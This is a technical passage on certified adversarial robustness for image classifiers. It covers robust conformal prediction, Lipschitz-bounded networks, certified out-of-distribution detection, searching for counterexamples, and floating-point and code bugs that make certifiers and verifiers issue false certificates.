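With 99 calibration inputs and α = 0.1, q is the 90th lowest score. If q is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If a new input comes from the same source as the calibration set, the score for its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Formally, the inputs must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The 90% is an average over inputs, so it may not hold for a particular class or kind of picture.

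An attack breaks the argument because the attacked input no longer comes from the same source. Suppose the true label has probability 0.25 on the original picture and 0.15 on the attacked one. With q = 0.8, the original picture's set contains the label, but the attacked picture's set does not.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) restores the guarantee in two ways. One keeps q unchanged and makes the correction at test time. A verifier computes an upper bound on each label's probability over the ball around the received picture, and the set includes every label whose upper bound is at least 1 − q. The original picture is in that ball, so in the example the true label's upper bound is at least 0.25 and the label stays in the set.

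The other method corrects during calibration and uses the minimum class probability directly. Each calibration score becomes one minus a sound lower bound on the true label's probability over the ball. This raises the scores and q, which lets more labels into every set. At test time, the method uses ordinary scores. The attacked picture's score for the true label cannot exceed the worst score in the ball around the original picture, and these worst scores are also exchangeable, so the ranking argument applies to them. A loose bound makes the sets larger, but the guarantee still holds.

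Correcting at test time requires an upper bound for every label of every new picture, but the user can choose a new radius each time. Correcting during calibration requires only one lower bound per calibration picture, but the user has to calibrate again to change the radius.

Jeary and colleagues tested both versions with CROWN and α-CROWN on networks without any special training, using L2 attacks with a radius of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other datasets. The target coverage, the share of sets that should contain the true label, was 90%. The smoothing method in the table corrects an earlier one whose guarantee ignored sampling error. The tuned version uses extra labelled data to adjust the scores.

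| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 labels): coverage, set size | CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | TinyImageNet (200 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8%, 1.7 | 89.0%, 6.7 | 88.6%, 38.2 |
| Smoothing | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
| Smoothing, tuned | 98.3%, 8.4 | 92.5%, 26.4 | 93.1%, 90.6 |
| Verifier, test time | 98.6%, 4.5 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 95.8%, 72.5 |
| Verifier, calibration | 99.5%, 5.0 | 98.3%, 23.7 | 96.5%, 77.8 |

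The plain smoothing method always returned every label, which is a valid but uninformative guarantee. The verifier gave much smaller sets. It took about 0.5 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10, 7.2 on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on TinyImageNet, where Jeary and colleagues used the faster CROWN. Computing the smoothed scores with 1,024 noisy copies took between 0.09 and 0.24 seconds.

The attack left the coverage of the ordinary sets only 1 to 2.2 percentage points below the target, and protecting against it made the sets roughly two to three times as large. A stronger attack might lower coverage further. The radii were also very small. In a CIFAR-10 picture stored with 256 levels per colour value, a radius of 0.03 lets an attacker change at most 58 of the 3,072 values by one level each. At the usual radius of 36/255, nearly five times as large, α-CROWN's bounds on ordinary networks would probably be too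 loose to help.

### Lipschitz bounds for prediction sets

A 1-Lipschitz network avoids the verifier. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, call their method lip-rcp. It uses networks in which each logit has Lipschitz constant L = 1, and replaces the softmax score with

s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((z_y − b)/T)

where b and T are fixed numbers. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the score changes by at most Lε/(4T) within the ball. This allowance is the same for every input, so subtracting it from the test scores gives the same sets as adding it to the calibration scores, and the choice between the two corrections disappears.

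Shifting the logit before applying the sigmoid, as with the log-odds, tightens the bound with no extra computation. The score falls whenever z_y rises, so an ordinary prediction set contains every label whose logit is at least some threshold t, and the robust set contains every label whose logit is at least t − Lε. The values of b and T no longer affect the sets.

The softmax score is worse here because it depends on all the logits. Massena and colleagues bound it by raising z_y by Lε and lowering every rival by Lε, which changes each margin by 2Lε. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.03, the robust sets averaged 2.38 labels with the softmax score and 1.72 with the sigmoid. With an ordinary network and no attack, the softmax was slightly better, averaging 1.09 labels compared with 1.14. The sigmoid score therefore gives smaller robust sets because it is easier to bound, although it isn't a class probability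 and its values for the different classes need not add up to 1. The comparison may exaggerate the softmax's disadvantage. If the last layer's weight rows for two classes have length 1 and are perpendicular, their margin has constant √2 instead of 2, so bounding the margins directly would have given smaller softmax sets.

On ImageNet, at radius 0.02 and a target of 90%, lip-rcp returned an average of 111 of the 1,000 labels, with 97.4% coverage, in 0.012 seconds per picture. A smoothing method that uses the whole distribution of scores took 7.9 seconds with 1,024 noisy copies and returned all 1,000 labels. More copies would have improved its results but required more computation. Massena and colleagues also got smaller sets than earlier methods did on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. But a set of 111 labels is too large for most decisions, and the method needs a network that already has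 a small Lipschitz constant.

Someone who prefers small sets can keep the ordinary ones and measure how far an attack could reduce their coverage. Massena and colleagues do this with a second set of m labelled inputs, separate from the calibration set. They count how often the true label provably stays in the ordinary set throughout the ball, then allow for sampling error. The resulting limits hold for all radii at once with a chosen probability. An earlier guarantee of this kind reused the calibration data, and Massena and colleagues show that this made its proof invalid. (Their own proof needs an extra allowance of 1/m, which their main theorem omits. With the 5,000 inputs they used for CIFAR-10, it is only 0.02 percentage points.)

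### A ceiling for unfamiliar inputs

A classifier of animals and vehicles also assigns probabilities to a picture of a chair. Ideally all of them are low, so that a threshold on the highest probability catches the picture. An attacker who wants the system to accept the chair has to raise any one of the probabilities, so the guarantee has to be a ceiling on all of them. If U_kj is an upper bound on z_k − z_j over the ball, then

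max_k p_k ≤ max over k of 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(−U_kj))

For each class, as Wei and colleagues point out, this is the same as their constant upper bound on the softmax.

For an L2 ball and logits with Lipschitz constant L, one can set U_kj = z_k − z_j + √2Lε. If L = 1 and a network gives ten classes equal logits on an unfamiliar image, no class can have a probability above 0.12 within radius 36/255 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, this upper bound rises to 0.45. The low temperatures that 1-Lipschitz networks need for confident predictions therefore also weaken this guarantee.

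*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) trained networks to have low upper bounds on confidence over L∞ balls. It computed the bounds U_kj with interval arithmetic and penalised the largest one on images from a collection of 50 million web images, while training normally on the classes of interest. For a picture of a chimpanzee, which is not a CIFAR-10 class, one network's probability for every class is provably at most 22.7% within an L∞ radius of 0.01. With ten classes, the lowest possible bound is 10%.

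They measured detection as the chance that a random familiar picture gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50%. The guaranteed score uses the ceiling for each unfamiliar picture in place of its confidence. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the source of unfamiliar pictures, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Detection | Under attack | Guaranteed |
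|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence on web images, no bounds | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Bounds on the easiest 80% of web images | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| Bounds on all web images | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The web images include some animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10's own classes. Requiring a low upper bound on confidence for all of them also lowers the confidence on familiar pictures, which is why the last network detects unfamiliar pictures poorly without an attack. The method works better when familiar and unfamiliar pictures differ more. A network trained on photographs of house numbers had a guaranteed score of 97.3% against CIFAR-100 pictures. But a digit classifier that separated handwritten letters from digits with a score of 99.0% had a guaranteed score of only 3.3% at an L∞ radius of 0.3.

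The networks kept nearly all their accuracy, unlike networks trained to certify labels, which had reached 71.2% on CIFAR-10 with interval training at an L∞ radius of 2/255. A low ceiling requires the network to be nearly flat only around unfamiliar pictures, and its probabilities can still change steeply around familiar ones. An attacker may therefore still be able to lower the confidence of a familiar picture until the system rejects it, and preventing that also requires a lower bound. A follow-up, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), reports guaranteed ceilings with almost no loss in accuracy or ordinary detection.

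### Disturbances outside the ball

All these guarantees hold only inside the ball, and many ordinary disturbances move the input outside it. Adding 0.01 to every colour value of a 32 by 32 picture, a brightness change few people would notice, moves the picture by an L2 distance of 0.55, about four times the usual radius of 36/255. If the left half of the picture is black and the right half white, shifting the boundary between them by one pixel changes 96 values by 1 each, a distance of 9.8. Cullen and colleagues warn that norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts, and that a user who trusts a "guarantee" may neglect other protections.

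In *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) describe the objection that the ball is both too small, because real attackers need not stay inside it, and too large, because few attackers can set every pixel exactly as they like. They reply that robustness in the ball is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They also argue that nobody can formally define which pictures mean the same thing, whereas a ball has an exact definition that anyone can test.

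The reply is sound when the realistic set of disturbances includes the whole L2 ball. If the class probability falls to 0.3 within a distance too small to see, it then falls at least that far over the realistic set. Failing the test is therefore informative, but passing it is little evidence of robustness to changes in brightness, rotation or a dirty lens. The argument is weaker for an attacker who can't control individual pixels, because the realistic set may then not include the ball. A clinic worried about scanner noise should measure the L2 distance between repeated scans of the same patient before choosing ε.

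The uses also differ in what they assume about the attacker and the data:

| Use | Bound on the probability | Attacker | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting above a threshold | Lower, for the chosen class | Moves the input by at most ε | No assumption |
| Worst Brier score | Both, for the highest probability | Moves each input by at most ε, without being able to change its label | True labels known; covers only the inputs in the calculation |
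| Conformal sets | Upper for every label, or lower for the true label of each calibration input | Moves test inputs by at most ε and leaves the calibration set alone | Original test inputs exchangeable with the calibration set |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Upper, for every class | Starts from an unfamiliar picture and moves it by at most ε | Each ceiling needs no assumption; detection scores apply to the collections tested |

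The conformal guarantee can fail without an attacker. If a hospital replaces its scanner after calibration, the new images are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and the change may be far larger than ε.

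## Checking a reported bound

Suppose a supplier reports that the probability of a class cannot fall below 0.7 within an L2 distance of 0.5 from a given input. Anyone who can run the network can search that ball for a counterexample, and one input that gives the class a probability below 0.7 refutes the claim.

### Searching the ball

The usual search is projected gradient descent. From an input v in the ball, it takes a step of length η in the direction that lowers the log-odds h fastest:

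u = v − η ∇h(v)/‖∇h(v)‖₂

If the step has left the ball, the search moves u straight back towards the centre until it reaches the surface:

v ← x + min(1, ε/‖u − x‖₂) (u − x)

With N steps, η should be at least 2ε/N, or the search cannot cross the ball. η should also shrink over time. In the small example network at radius 3, a search that starts at x with η = 0.3 lowers w·x from 2 to 0.2, steps over the fold to −0.1, and then alternates between these two values forever. The lowest probability it finds is sigmoid(0.1) = 0.525, but the true minimum is 0.5. Halving η whenever progress stops closes this gap. A program should also record the lowest probability it finds, since the last one may be higher.

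Restarts from random inputs help the search avoid poor local minima. In the earlier linear example with margins 2 − u and 2.5 + u, starts below u = −0.25 lead to a probability of 0.786 and starts above it lead to the true minimum, 0.715. A random start between −1 and 1 therefore misses the minimum with probability 3/8, and the chance that ten independent starts all miss it is about 1 in 18,000. A real network may have many local minima, and few starts may lead to the lowest. In high dimensions nearly all random points of a ball lie close to its surface, so a start from x is also worth including.

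### Vanishing gradients

The search uses the log-odds because the gradient of the probability almost disappears when the network is confident. By the chain rule,

∇p_y = p_y(1 − p_y) ∇h

and the factor in front shrinks quickly:

| Log-odds | Probability | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 |

In exact arithmetic, dividing the gradient by its length cancels the factor p(1 − p), but a computer may round this factor to zero before the division. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + exp(−h) rounds to 1 once h exceeds about 16.6, so the computed sigmoid is exactly 1 and p(1 − p) is exactly 0.

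At temperature 0.1, the small network's log-odds at x are 20. A 32-bit search that starts at x and uses the gradient of the probability never moves, so it returns a minimum of 1 at every radius. The true minimum at radius 3 is still 0.5, and a search on the log-odds finds it. The program must compute the log-odds from the logits, because log(p/(1 − p)) is infinite once p has rounded to 1.

### Reading the result

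A refutation counts only if the input lies in the ball. Rounding in the projection can leave it slightly outside, so one should recompute the distance in higher precision and allow no tolerance. The 2026 verification competition similarly requires submitted inputs to meet the input limits exactly. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the limits, but Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem. One verifier could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one, and both answers would count as correct. If the network's output meets the conditions for a counterexample only to within 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the organisers do not use its answer to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

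When the search finds nothing below the bound, a narrow gap between them is good evidence that both are close to the true minimum, provided the bound is sound. A wide gap may come from a loose bound, a weak search or both. For the small network at radius 3, the margin's Lipschitz constant gives a bound of 0.269 and a good search finds the true minimum of 0.5, so the gap comes entirely from the bound. At temperature 0.1, the true minimum is still 0.5, but the same constant gives a bound of 0.00005 and the failed search on the probability gives 1, so both contribute to the gap. To find the source of a gap, one can run the search with more restarts or use a slower method to compute a tighter bound for a few inputs.

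Failing to find a counterexample does not prove a bound, even when the search is thorough. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks nearby, planting 206 counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a benchmark of this kind in which every property is false, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug.

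### Spectral norms from below and from above

The power method approaches a spectral norm from below because, for any nonzero vector v, ‖Wv‖₂/‖v‖₂ is at most ‖W‖₂, with equality only when v points in a direction that W stretches most. Stopping early therefore underestimates the norm and makes the certified radius too large, as Brau and colleagues warn. More steps may not help if the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction that W stretches most.

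Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It works on the matrix itself, starting with M_0 = W:

M_{i+1} = M_iᵀ M_i, and ‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖M_n‖_F^(1/2ⁿ)

The Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is at least as large as the largest one. Each step of Gram iteration squares the singular values, which makes the largest one dominate the sum, and taking a root at the end undoes the squaring. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) proves that every step gives a valid upper bound and that convergence is almost quadratic.

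Suppose a matrix has singular values 1 and 0.9, and the power method starts with a vector whose component in the weaker direction is ten times its component in the stronger one. This start is realistic because, in a layer with 100 inputs, a random vector typically has only about a tenth of its length in any particular direction.

| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.902 | 1.134 |
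| 2 | 0.902 | 1.046 |
| 4 | 0.905 | 1.001 |
| 10 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

If ten layers each had a true norm of 1 and an estimated norm of 0.905, the product of the estimates would be 0.37 instead of 1, and the certified radius would be 2.7 times too large.

### A certifier with a proof, and one with bugs

Even a correct formula can give false certificates if the program that computes it has a bug. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the published code for GloRo, the training method with an extra "not certified" class. They found three ways to make the code certify inputs that are not robust.

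The most damaging error was in the code for the power method, which rescales its vector to length 1 after each step. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing by it. When the weights were small, the vector could be much shorter than 10⁻⁹, so the rescaled vector came out too short and the estimate of the norm was too low.

To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network with no protection against attacks, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. Halving a ReLU's input halves its output, so the logits stayed the same, as did the true product of the norms. But the computed constants became tiny. The GloRo code then reported that the network was correct and certifiably robust at L2 radius 1.58 on 98.42% of the 10,000 test images. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the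 certified images.

The second bug is in how the code handled ties. It should have excluded only the winning class when computing the highest rival logit, but it excluded every class whose logit equalled the winner's. If all the logits are equal, no rivals remain, and the code certifies the input at any radius, although the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent. The third problem is rounding, which made the code compute Lipschitz constants of zero for a network with weights around 10⁻³⁸, so it certified everything.

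Any certifier can be tested quickly for two of these failures. For ReLU layers without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number should not change the Lipschitz constant. An input with tied logits should never get a positive certified radius.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a language in which a computer checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The certifier uses Gram iteration in exact fractions. Repeated squaring makes the entries grow very quickly, so the program rescales the matrix at each step, truncates the entries to 16 decimal places, and adds a proven limit on the resulting error.

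The verified program's bounds are almost as tight as the original code's. On an MNIST network trained with GloRo, it certified 95.74% of the test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original code. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% were truly robust. The original code was therefore nearly right on this network, which nobody had tampered with. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 one, though each image then took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

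### The units of the input

A certified radius depends on how the inputs are scaled. Many image classifiers first subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation, such as 0.25. The subtraction doesn't affect distances, but dividing by 0.25 multiplies them by 4. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 in the normalized values therefore has constant 4 in the original pixel values, and a certified radius of 0.4 becomes 0.1. If the three colour channels have different divisors, dividing the Lipschitz constant by the smallest one gives a bound that holds for all of them. Mixing up pixel scales causes a similar error, since a radius of 36 on a scale from 0 to 255 is 0.141 on a scale from 0 to 1.

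Suppose the small network's input (1.2, 1.6) came from dividing a raw input (0.3, 0.4) by 0.25. The fold is at distance 0.5 in raw units, so the true minimum probability within a raw distance of 1 is 0.5. Dividing by 0.25 raises the Lipschitz constant from 1 to 4, which gives a correct lower bound of sigmoid(2 − 4) = 0.119. Someone who forgets the division uses the constant 1 and reports sigmoid(2 − 1) = 0.731, which is above the true minimum and therefore not a lower bound.

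An attack can repeat this mistake by searching a ball of radius 1 in the divided values. The lowest probability it finds is then 0.731, which seems to confirm the false bound. The attack should search over raw inputs and run each one through the whole pipeline, including the division.

### Rounding in the deployed network

A certifier that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates for a network that runs in floating point. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for such certificates from the verified certifier when the networks run in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The search crossed the decision boundary and then closed in on it from both sides. For all three networks, it found certified inputs with a differently classified neighbour inside the certified distance. The looseness of a global Lipschitz constant therefore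 does not always absorb the rounding errors.

Those distances were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic they rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. When Murray instead attacked ordinary test images at the usual radii, allowing only 8-bit pixel values, the search refuted no certificates. For naturally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding therefore seems a minor concern at practical radii.

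An attacker who supplies the weights can make rounding error a serious problem. Murray added a million to the input of every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. Near one million, 32-bit numbers are 1/16 apart, so adding a million to 1.03 and subtracting it again gives 1. The Lipschitz constants did not change, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, but the search refuted 24 of them. After similar changes to other networks, it refuted 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9% of those issued). The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

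A larger Lipschitz constant cannot repair this, because rounding can make the output jump between two inputs that are as close as the number format allows. Murray keeps the exact network's constant and adds a separate allowance for rounding over the whole ball. The same idea works for a probability. If the computed log-odds differ from the exact ones by at most D everywhere in the ball, then

p_y ≥ sigmoid(h(x) − √2 Lε − 2D)

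where h(x) is the computed value. One D covers the rounding at x and the other covers it at the perturbed input. (Rounding in the sigmoid itself needs a further small allowance.) With D = 0.001, a bound of 0.731 falls by only 0.0004.

Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and took milliseconds per input. It certified nearly as many correctly classified images as before, except on CIFAR-10. There, extra measurements in 64-bit arithmetic restored most of the lost certificates. The theory has a computer-checked proof, but the Python program used in the experiments does not.

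Verifiers that examine the network layer by layer have the same weakness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found counterexamples to a complete verifier's robustness results for an existing network. They also built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong answers. Szász and colleagues designed networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's operations and behave differently once deployed. Every verifier in the study gave wrong answers for these networks.

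Training in low precision can also leave the layers of a supposedly 1-Lipschitz network with norms slightly above 1. *LipNeXt* trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%, and keeps its matrices only approximately orthogonal between resets. If 32 layers each had a norm of 1.003 instead of 1, the product of the norms would be 1.10. One should therefore compute the norms from the final stored weights, even when the design is supposed to guarantee them.

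### Testing the verifier

If a verifier produced the bound, the verifier's answers on problems with known solutions are also evidence about whether the bound is correct. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tests five leading verifiers on 225 problems designed to be robust over L∞ balls.

One of their constructions resembles the small example network. Its hidden units come in pairs that receive t + γ and −t + γ, where t depends on the input and γ is positive. The two values add up to 2γ, so the larger is always at least γ. The chosen class's logit is the smallest of these larger values over all pairs, and all rival logits are 0, so the network is robust everywhere. But a verifier that treats the units separately has to allow for both units in a pair being off at once. PyRAT solved all 14 problems of this type, α,β-CROWN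 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2. The fifth verifier, nnenum, did not support these networks.

Across all 225 problems, the verifiers wrongly reported eight as not robust. Marabou made five of these errors, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of them to numerical tolerances, for example when the test radius was 99.9% of the exact one. The labels for the 22 problems with polynomial networks are not proven, because they depend on a numerical search from 50 random starts that found no decision boundary in the box.

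A convincing test of a verifier needs non-robust problems as well as robust ones, because robust problems cannot reveal the more dangerous error, a false proof of robustness. Troxell and colleagues found such an error when they separately tested problems with radii larger than the exact robustness radius. A network is not robust if any rival class can win, but one verifier returned only the result for the last rival it checked. If an earlier rival could win and the last could not, it reported the network as robust. The developers have since fixed the bug.

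### What to ask for

Someone who receives a lower bound on a class probability needs the following information to judge it:

1. The norm that defines the ball.
2. The radius and its units, such as 0.141 for pixel values from 0 to 1 before any normalisation.
3. The temperature of the softmax, and the class probability at the original input.
4. The source of the Lipschitz constant or relaxation, and whether the method bounds it from the safe side. A constant estimated from sampled gradients, as in CLEVER, does not support a guarantee.
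5. The arithmetic of both the certifier and the deployed network, with any allowance for rounding and, for a smoothed network, for sampling error.
6. The lowest probability that an attack found in the same ball, with its objective, number of steps and number of restarts.
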